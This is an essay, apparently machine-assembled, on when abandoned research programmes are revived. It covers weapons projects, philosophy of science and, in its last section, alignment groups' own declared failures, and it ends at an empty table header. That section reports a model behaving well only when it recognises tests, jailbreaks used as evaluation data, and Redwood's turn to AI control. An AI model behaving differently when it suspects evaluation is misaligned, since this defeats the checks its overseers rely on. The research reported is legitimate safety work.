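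Nobody has yet shown that the interceptors work from orbit. Scoles, in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, describes a vast constellation of weapons that does not yet exist. The Space.com article *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* cites critics who say that defending against only ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. It also gives cost estimates for the whole shield, from the White House's $175 billion to $3.6 trillion. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, insists that the interceptors are physically possible and that American companies have the technology. He may well be right about a single interception, but the critics are objecting to the number of satellites needed to have one in the right place.

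The aim has narrowed too. The headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against small attacks and strikes on the country's leaders, which is much less than Reagan promised. A limited aim needs fewer satellites, so it is easier to justify on physical and cost grounds.

Politics could end the revival before the decisive test. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports a warning that the shield's association with Trump, partisan disputes and an expected price of $1 trillion put it at risk. In November 2026, however, Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing on funds already committed from the 2026 financial year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

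### The Navy railgun

A railgun fires a projectile with electricity instead of explosives. A bank of capacitors sends a huge current up one metal rail, across the base of the projectile and back down a parallel rail. The current creates a magnetic field that pushes the projectile forward with a force

*F* = ½*L*′*I*²

where *I* is the current and *L*′ (the inductance per metre) depends on the shape and spacing of the rails. The US Navy wanted a shot with about 32 megajoules of energy, enough to throw 10 kilograms at 2.5 kilometres a second. Over a 10-metre barrel, that takes an average force of 3.2 million newtons. If *L*′ is 0.5 microhenries per metre, a typical value, the current has to be about 3.6 million amperes, roughly a hundred times that of a lightning bolt. All of it flows through a contact that is sliding along the rails at several times the speed of sound.

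The US Navy began its railgun project in 2005, and the gun reached 33 megajoules in a laboratory in 2010. Producing the energy was easier than keeping the barrel intact. *China Bolted an Electromagnetic Railgun to the Bow of a Type 072III* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that the barrel needed replacing after about two dozen shots, whereas an ordinary naval gun's barrel lasts for thousands. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years and never got the gun to sea.

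In 2021 the Navy halted work on its railgun. It cited tight budgets, the difficulty of fitting the gun into a ship's combat systems, and the promise of other weapons, mainly hypersonic missiles. It called the decision a pause and stored the equipment for possible future use. The railgun's projectile had already found another use in 2020, when an ordinary army howitzer fired one and shot down a drone standing in for a cruise missile.

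The US Navy fired its prototype railgun again in February 2025, during three days of tests in New Mexico, about three and a half years after it stopped work on the gun. GeekWeek's *USA wracają do railguna. Marynarka testuje broń przyszłości* and Antena 3's *Americanii au testat din nou tunul electromagnetic, după ani de pauză* both report that the Navy ran the tests for an office that works on hypersonic weapons. Antena 3 cautions that the tests don't mean the gun is about to enter service. The gun is planned for a proposed class of battleships named after Trump, but Sisk (2026), in *China calls Trump battleship ‘easier target’ amid mixed US reception*, cites analysts who doubt that the ship is realistic. The railgun is back at the testing stage and still has no proven barrel.

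Other countries kept working on railguns. Japan has fired one from a ship and hit a target vessel, according to Forces News' *Furious firepower*. Kazianis reports that a Chinese landing ship has carried one since 2017 and that Chinese researchers claim 120 shots in a row without a failure. If that claim is true, the Navy was wrong to think that barrel wear would remain a problem for long, though it may still have been right to prefer missiles.

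### What a restart shows

| Project | Who stopped it, and why | What changed | Dormancy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | President Kennedy: little prospect of a useful aircraft, and missiles did the job | Nothing that would make the shielding light | 65 years so far | Not revived |
| Molten-salt reactor | Atomic Energy Commission and its successor: technical problems and a preferred rival | Chinese money and new alloys | About 35 years | Revived for electricity; not yet vindicated |
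| B-1 bomber | President Carter: cruise missiles were cheaper | The president, and parts of the design | About 4 years | Vindicated for conventional bombing; original aim untested |
| Space-based interceptors | Clinton administration: end of the Cold War, cost and a treaty | Cheaper launches, no treaty and a new president | About 31 years | Revived for a narrower aim; no interception yet |
| Navy railgun | The Navy: budget, ship integration and rival weapons | Interest in hypersonic weapons and a proposed battleship | About 3.5 years | Test firings only |

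Four of the five projects came back in some form, but these are well-known cases, not a sample.

Companies shelve some drugs for business reasons too, but a revived drug then has to pass a trial, and the result is some evidence about whether the first decision was right. A weapons programme may need only a change of government to restart. The B-1 returned to production without new evidence about whether it could reach its targets, and space-based interceptors got their first contracts years before the test that could vindicate them. These restarts don't show that Carter was wrong in 1977 or that Clinton was wrong in 1993, because nobody has tested the point in dispute in either case.

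Fewer organisations can also revive an abandoned weapon than an abandoned drug. A company that gives up a molecule can sell it to hundreds of others, while an American weapon has one main customer. If that customer gives up, revival usually depends on a foreign government starting its own programme, as China did with molten salt reactors. People in the country that gave up can easily overlook these programmes.

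Secrecy makes both a project's cancellation and its revival harder to judge. In 1977 the public could not weigh stealth against the B-1 because the government had not disclosed its stealth work. Guetlein has acknowledged that Americans haven't heard what is going on in Golden Dome because the programme has been protecting its secrets, so outsiders can't check whether it has an answer to the objection about numbers.

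Expertise can disappear even when the government still has its files. In the 2000s the American nuclear-weapons agency needed more of a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. They discovered that the original had depended on an impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The earlier workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

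Good records make a retry much cheaper, though they won't prevent that kind of loss. China could start from Oak Ridge's results, and the Navy could take its railgun out of storage. DARPA has been less careful. Richardson found that the agency had few ways to promote a technology once its programme had ended and the manager had left, and advised it to try again with good products when the timing improved. In 2015 GAO recommended that DARPA share more technical data from completed programmes. The Pentagon refused, and GAO closed the recommendation without any action.

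## Theories of when a research programme should be given up

Landau's calculation against field theory and the much better performance of a rival to Princeton's stellarator both seemed good reasons to stop. Philosophers of science have tried to say in general when such reasons are good enough. Their answers help interpret a low revival rate, which doesn't by itself show whether researchers stopped too early.

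### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The best-known answer comes from Imre Lakatos. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he argued that a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of others that they change when something goes wrong. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the laws and looked for a mistake elsewhere, such as in their account of how the atmosphere bends light, or proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it.

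Every programme has results it can't explain, so Lakatos didn't count these as proof of failure. He called a programme progressive if changes to its protective belt lead to predictions of new facts, and some of the predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared on schedule after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its members only change the belt to fit known facts.

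Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits, made successful predictions after 1913, but by the early 1920s physicists were patching it to fit one awkward measurement after another. One patch was the idea that electrons spin, although the surface of a spinning electron would have had to move faster than light. Wave mechanics then explained what Bohr's theory had explained and much more. Physicists no longer picture the electron as a turning ball, but they kept the idea of spin when they dropped Bohr's orbits, so even a late patch to a failing programme can contain something worth saving.

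Lakatos held that the only objective reason to reject a programme is a rival that explains its past successes and predicts more. Even then, the defeated programme may later recover. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, seemed for decades to lag behind a theory of heat that did not rely on atoms. It overtook its rival in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid.

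Lakatos's most detailed example of a programme surviving contrary evidence is a hypothesis about atomic weights. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many measured weights weren't, including chlorine's, at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving the methods of purification. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, frustrated by the elements that still didn't fit, concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, accepted Stas's measurements but replied that the methods might still be at fault.

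The explanation came in the 1910s from Ernest Rutherford's circle, who were studying radioactivity. Atoms of one element can have different weights and still behave identically in chemical reactions. About 76% of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35, and the other 24% are close to 37, so the average is

0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

No chemical method could have separated them, however careful the chemist.

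Lakatos regarded Prout's programme as progressive with "considerable hitches", so the case doesn't strictly show that a degenerating programme can recover. He also admits to tidying up the history. The real Prout denied any exceptions and put chlorine at exactly 36. Prout was also only partly vindicated, because the weights of individual atoms are close to whole numbers but not exact, and atoms contain neutrons as well as the protons and electrons found in hydrogen. But Stas made much the same mistake as Landau when he drew too broad a conclusion from his measurements, which were sound. Persistence alone wouldn't have rescued the hypothesis, because the missing idea came from a field that Prout's supporters weren't working in.

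### A standard without a deadline

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher sceptical of all fixed rules of method, objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. An apparent decline may be the start of a long advance, so a scientist whose programme is degenerating can always ask for another ten years. Feyerabend dismissed Lakatos's standard as a verbal ornament because it rules nothing out.

Lakatos replied that he was grading programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record and the successes and failures of both programmes are always public. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk.

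Lakatos was much stricter with institutions. He thought journal editors should usually refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme, and foundations should refuse to fund them. His standard therefore does rule some things out, but mainly for editors and funders, and he left them to decide by common sense when a programme has reached that point.

Lakatos's advice works better for cheap research than for expensive research. A theorist can carry on in private for years, but nobody can build a stellarator or run a drug trial that way. If every foundation followed his advice, the comebacks he wanted to allow for would rarely happen in fields that need equipment. His demand for an honest record is easier to defend, because outsiders can use the record whatever the researchers decide. It also allows researchers to admit failure and carry on.

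### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, at least for now, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved far fewer in total. Otherwise a new theory could hardly get started, since an old one has had more time to solve problems.

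People who give up on a programme may think it is false, or may only think it is no longer worth pursuing. Stas stopped accepting Prout's hypothesis, while Polyakov stopped pursuing the bootstrap in three dimensions but never said it was false. A statement that an idea is wrong is evidence about the idea, but a decision to work on something else may only show that progress had slowed or that another project looked better.

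Laudan's advice also needs a period over which to measure the rate of progress, so Feyerabend's complaint applies to it too. And a rule that is sensible for one person can be bad for a field if everyone follows it. In 1969 tokamaks were improving quickly and Princeton's stellarators weren't, so the tokamak was the better choice for almost any physicist. But if every physicist had chosen it, nobody would have been left to find out how to stop stellarators leaking plasma.

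### A model of premature abandonment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to study this problem. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapted the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse.
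2. Each researcher starts with a personal probability that the new method is better, and uses it if that probability is above 50%.
3. Each tries the chosen method and gets a result. Results from the old method reveal nothing about the new one.
4. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they have links with, and revise their probabilities.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until everyone uses the old method, or until everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

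Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D, and a new treatment that really is better. A bad result has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so here it is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. To revise the probability that the treatment is better, a researcher converts it to odds and multiplies the odds by 2/3 for each bad result.

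Only C and D believe in the new treatment enough to try it. Suppose both get bad results and everyone hears about them. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. Two bad results lower them to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, at first | After two bad results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
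| D | 66% | 46% |

All four are now below 50%, so nobody tries the new treatment again and no further result can correct the mistake. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Nobody has reasoned badly, but if D hadn't heard about C's result, D would still have been at 56% and would have run another experiment.

The risk grows if the four carry on. When they share everything, they give up once bad results outnumber good ones by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%, by a standard formula for random walks. If nobody shares, C stops when bad results lead by one and D stops when they lead by two, which have probabilities of 2/3 and 4/9. The chance that both stop is 2/3 × 4/9, or 30%. Secrecy makes it more likely that somebody keeps using the better treatment, but A and B never hear of its successes and never adopt it.

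In the model, the only permanent mistake is dropping a better method, because the group then gets no more information about it. A group that adopts a worse method keeps getting results from it and eventually finds out that it is worse. Drug companies face the same imbalance when they decide whether to shelve a drug.

### The effect of links and stubbornness

Zollman ran the model 10,000 times for each of several networks. Groups found the better method more often in a ring, where each researcher hears only from two neighbours, than in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. A ring with one extra researcher at the centre, linked to all the others, fell between the two. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found that, on average, groups with fewer links were more reliable but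 slower. In a network with few links, discouraging results reach fewer researchers, which leaves others to continue with the new method, but encouraging results also spread slowly.

Stubbornness, like missing links between researchers, can keep a field from giving up a good method too early. In a later version of the model, neither method's success rate is known at the start, and researchers can begin with opinions as firm as if they had already seen thousands of trials. The ring was still the most reliable network when opinions were weak, but the complete network did best when they were very firm, because its members took longer to give up on a method and then had plenty of evidence to settle the question. Stubborn researchers in a ring often hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds of experiments, which Zollman counted as failure. He concluded that a field needs variety that lasts long enough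 to protect good ideas from early bad luck, but not so long that researchers never agree.

The case for fewer links is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that, in simulations with other settings, limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the group is small, its experiments are small or the methods are nearly equal. The problem in Zollman's later version is very hard. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, and each experiment has 1,000 trials, so chance typically shifts a result by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference. A group that settles on the worse method loses only about one success in every thousand trials.

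Real researchers seldom know whether their problem is one where sharing less would help, so the model gives them little reason to do so. The more general point, that having people work on different methods for a while helps, is less sensitive to the model's settings. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science*, warn that ways of maintaining this variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

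### Testing the model against the history of ulcers

Zollman's main historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. According to Zollman, Palmer's study was so widely read and convincing that researchers stopped looking for bacteria, much as two bad results stopped A, B, C and D.

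A few people still pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Doctors now treat most of these ulcers as an infection, so the bacterial idea was vindicated for its original aim.

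The weak point in Zollman's account is the role it gives Palmer. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed the 162 relevant ones they could obtain. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", or a longer word containing it, appeared in 145 of the articles. Researchers had largely dropped the bacterial idea at least a decade before Palmer published.

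The search covers one language and one decade, and it relies on the database's subject labels, many of them assigned by software. It can't show exactly when the idea lost support. But if researchers had still taken bacteria seriously as an alternative to acid in those years, more than four of the 162 papers would surely have mentioned them.

Radomski and colleagues describe several earlier reasons for the decline. Some researchers had claimed to find the responsible bacteria, but others couldn't reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in the teeth and tonsils, and he recommended surgery to remove its sources. Meanwhile, cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid helped many patients, and during the Second World War doctors increasingly blamed stress. Doctors therefore had more than two theories to choose from, unlike the researchers in the model.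 As in the physics cases, the bacterial theory later succeeded in a form its critics hadn't tested.

Radomski and colleagues also doubt that wide circulation usually protects an error, because more critics then see it. Palmer even cited a paper that had warned about the stain. This argument is weaker if few people were still working on bacteria, since few would have had a reason to check. Radomski and colleagues raise another doubt that is harder to answer. They know of no community that dropped a better theory mainly because a misleading result had spread, which is what a suitable replacement for the ulcer case would require. Fields usually split over such results, and some people carry on, as the Garching group did with stellarators.

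The bacterial theory of ulcers remains a clear case of wrongful abandonment, and Šešelja and Christian Straßer had argued earlier that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Zollman's mechanism probably didn't cause the abandonment, though it could still operate in other cases. Radomski and colleagues accept that a simplified model can show that something is possible without matching any real episode.

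The model can't show how often good ideas are lost in this way, because the answer depends on numbers that the modeller chooses. The 44% in the example of the four researchers is based on the assumption that a result points the right way 60% of the time. If results were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give (0.1/0.9)², or about 1%. Only records of real programmes can narrow that range, but the counts of revived drugs and Mizrahi's samples of past theories both leave out the good ideas that nobody tried again.

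## What alignment groups have said about their own failed research

Alignment groups rarely announce that their own research has failed. More often the work slows down and people leave, or a critic says the research failed. MIRI and Google DeepMind's interpretability team are the best-documented exceptions, and Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, reported a smaller failure in 2022. All three stopped pursuing an idea, in Laudan's sense of pursuit, without concluding that it was false.

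### MIRI's 2017 research

Most AI systems today learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers to reduce the system's errors. Nobody fully understands how the resulting system reaches its answers, because nobody designed it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for another way to build AI, one that designers could understand well enough to align. MIRI described three strands of this work: new low-level foundations for optimisation, ways of making parts of cognition transparent, and experiments on particular alignment problems.

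This was MIRI's largest project for the next three years. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Nate Soares, the executive director, said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Soares didn't know whether the research had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Only a flaw in the theory would count directly against the core idea, and he and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

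MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly. Feyerabend had complained that Lakatos set no time limit for a struggling programme, but MIRI believed it was working to a deadline. It expected somebody to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and thought alignment research had to be ready by then. On that view, it makes sense to drop an idea that may be right but is developing too slowly. An outsider who expects AGI much later than MIRI did has less reason to accept the decision.

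MIRI also had no better approach to switch to. Princeton gave up stellarators for tokamaks, which were plainly ahead, but MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said their next attempts would probably not resemble the approaches popular elsewhere.

The statement covered only part of MIRI's work. Its researchers also continued to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to reason and pursue goals. In 2020 this work produced Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Standard models assume that an agent exchanges signals with its surroundings through a fixed channel, but in Cartesian frames the boundary between the two depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.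 MIRI published both but kept the bulk of its research private, including most of the 2017 project.

Some of the staff on the 2017 project left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. MIRI abandoned it gradually, continuing to support it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. No technical account of the work appears to have come out since, and outsiders do not appear to have taken it up.

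By the start of 2024, MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress in time, and they had found policymakers more willing to listen than expected. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had decided on "parting ways" with researchers. A reader's reply suggests these were the agent foundations group. The reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't sponsor the research that a pause would allow time for.

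Agent foundations therefore lost its main sponsor, though its researchers had not declared it a failure. Similarly, Amgen dropped obicetrapib while the drug's founders still believed in it. Kosoy, for example, has continued her work outside MIRI. A count of abandoned agendas should separate this case from the 2017 project, which its leaders gave up.

At the end of 2024, MIRI confirmed its shift away from technical research and reported that its reserves would last about two years. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban on building superhuman AI. MIRI kept the same priorities going into 2026, and there is no public sign that it has returned to the 2017 research.

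### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A neural network represents whatever it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single concept, so people can't learn much by reading the numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few features from a large fixed set:

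x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a list of the same length that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, usually zero. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the number of features in use. In one of DeepMind's experiments, the SAEs had about 131,000 features for lists of 3,584 activations. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept, so they could tell what a network was representing.

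In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study their basic science. On 26 March 2025 the team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that it was cutting this work back. In it, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described testing whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods could not.

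Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, so a probe can rely on accidental patterns in those examples and then fail on new ones. Smith's team expected that a detector using only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would avoid these patterns and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

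The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models, and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a chatbot into helping with harmful requests, such as instructions to play a character without morals. They also disguised some harmless requests as harmful ones by asking the chatbot only to count the words in a harmful text. The final test included jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

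Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Smith and colleagues don't state the scale for the differences in the last row, but it is presumably the same.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
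| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training examples | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's version of the activations | About 0.002 lower than the first row | 0.048 lower, or 0.039 after extra training on chats |

The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAE detectors did well on familiar requests and worse on new ones, while the linear probe did almost as well on new requests as on familiar ones. The last row shows that an SAE loses information when it rewrites the activations. On the new requests, a probe using the rewritten version would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE detectors and the linear probe.

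SAEs did help to expose flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar flaws before the comparison. They acknowledge that doing so favoured the linear probe, which would otherwise probably have learned the same accidental patterns.

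The team based its decision on other research as well as this experiment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried probes on a wide range of datasets and found that simple methods could match SAEs, even at spotting flawed data. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team were co-authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that apparent successes kept disappearing once they found a strong simple method to compare SAEs with. Other groups had reported poor results for SAEs at steering a model's output and at making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

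Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and didn't think them useless, but they doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and thought the field had invested too much in them. They had the same doubt about related methods such as transcoders, which approximate a step of the network's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. The team later reported that these methods had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs.

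### Replies and later results

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims for SAEs. In his view, it tested whether detectors work better when they use only a few readable concepts. That might not be true even with a perfect SAE, one with a readable feature for every concept, so it might not beat a linear probe at this task.

A reader of the announcement argued that an SAE's features contain less information than the original activations, so a detector built on them is at a disadvantage. The network's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the one in the labelled examples, in which case an SAE that had found the network's concept would score lower for it.

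Smith and colleagues partly agree. They are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform other methods. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would be a basic limit on the method. Or their SAEs may have missed the right concepts, which better training might fix. They could not tell which, and said it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones. In reply to Marks, Nanda said he had relied on the whole record. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

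That argument has held up fairly well, although other groups never stopped working on SAEs. The day after the announcement, Anthropic published studies that used a kind of transcoder to trace how its model Claude works. One finding was that Claude plans rhymes before writing a line of verse, which DeepMind's team counts as a real discovery. Marks and his colleagues had also used an SAE to find a goal they had hidden in a model, though they later found that searching the training data worked well too.

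Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) come closest to reviving SAEs on one of the failed tasks. In *Steering LLMs?*, they find that SAEs can steer models better than simple methods, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs had done worse. If other researchers reproduce this, DeepMind will have one fewer reason for cutting back, but the poor detection results will remain.

Other recent evidence is less favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features so they could count how many an SAE found. A February version of the paper reports only 9%. The conference version reports that three of the four leading designs found 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The new wording suggests that the fourth design did better, which would matter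 to anyone planning a retry. The results also show that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features behind them.

### The wider retreat from reverse-engineering

DeepMind's team later gave up the larger goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, which means explaining everything a network computes in terms people can follow. SAEs had been one step towards that goal. Robert Wiblin's interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in July 2025, describes him as having already moved away from that hope. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new position, which Nanda (2025) presented in a talk dated 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers answered the question of whether they were just giving up by saying that, in a strictly technical sense, they were.

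The team was disappointed by its own progress and other people's, partly because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) never reproduced a network's activations completely. Larger SAEs picked up concepts that smaller ones had missed, but a substantial error remained. The team also blamed its own methods. In 2024 it had judged SAEs mainly by how closely they matched the activations for a given number of features, and it didn't know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It now wanted to measure progress on tasks that matter for safety.

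The DeepMind researchers' main example came from Anthropic. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. After Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction in the activations that corresponded to recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the best direction, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind researchers chose this case to illustrate their view, which they say rests on many other projects.

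The Google DeepMind team cannot rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and money, and wants it to continue as one approach among several. For exploratory work, the team recommends that researchers stop after about two weeks and decide whether to go on. It thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. Zollman worried about the opposite mistake, giving up too early. DeepMind draws on experience and offers no data on which mistake is more common.

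The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that curiosity about deep questions has often driven the most important science, and that nobody could have foreseen the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's theories. To him, everyone in AI safety seemed to have "given up". Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that such improvements could substantially reduce the risk. The two disagree partly about alignment itself. Ngo trusts only work that aims at a principled understanding, so he sees a greater loss when a group gives up an ambitious goal.

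Others have kept the ambitious goal. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, have trained networks in which most connections are zero, so that people can trace the few that are left.

### Redwood's classifier and agendas without a declaration

Redwood's failure concerned one project, not a whole agenda. Its researchers wanted a language model that would continue stories without ever describing an injury. They trained a second model, a classifier, to reject continuations that described one, then looked for examples that fooled it and retrained it on those, a method called adversarial training. People using a search tool then needed about 26 minutes to fool the classifier, up from 13. But random sampling still turned up failures, and Redwood admitted in 2022 that it had fallen well short of its aim.

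Redwood added that it had not shown adversarial training can't work, since its own training choices might have caused the failure. The group has since concentrated on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. AI companies now use classifiers to block dangerous answers, but their aim is to make misuse harder, a lower goal than the near-perfect reliability Redwood wanted.

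*Have we already lost?* (2026), a forum post, lists several other ambitious agendas that have produced less than people hoped. One is the Alignment Research Center's attempt to extract what a model knows, which relies on mathematical explanations of the model's behaviour. According to the post, none of the agendas has paid off "in a massive way", but work on each continues. They do not belong with the declared failures, because the research is still active and the judgement comes from outside the groups doing it.

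### What each group left for a retry

Anyone who wanted to retry MIRI's 2017 project would have little to start from. MIRI described its aims in general terms and gave three possible causes of failure, but named no specific obstacle that a new team could try to remove. Much of the knowledge is presumably in the heads of people who now do other work, as it was with Fogbank.

An outsider could resume work on SAEs within days. DeepMind released its SAEs for Gemma 2 as Gemma Scope, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2 for a newer family of models, although it had cut back its SAE research. The team had already published one of its improved designs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues. The code for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is also public, so an outsider could run the same tests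 on a new version of the SAE.

Smith and colleagues also listed obstacles, including feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some examples because a more specific one responds to them instead. A recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, had already reduced this problem. They said they might return to the work if somebody made significant progress on the main problems, or if they found an especially important and tractable direction.

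Smith and colleagues also shared an unfinished idea for dealing with some SAE features that respond to more than a tenth of the words and word fragments a model reads. People often can't tell what these features mean. The standard penalty depends only on the average response rate, so it is the same for one feature that responds half the time and another that never responds as for two features that each respond a quarter of the time. Smith and colleagues added a squared term to discourage very frequent responses. To illustrate, suppose the penalty for a feature with response rate *p* is *p* + *p*²/0.1. The total penalty is then 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 for the uneven pair and 2 × (0.25 + 0.625) = 1.75 for the even pair, so training favours the even pair.

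The change removed most of the very frequent features and made the sparse autoencoder (SAE) only slightly less accurate. The team didn't know whether those features were useless or just hard to interpret. The team said it would probably have checked further if it had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to publish the idea than to keep it private.

The table answers the five questions for each declared failure and adds what is available to a new team.

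| Programme | Who gave up, and why | What has changed since | Time since the declaration | Available for a retry | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
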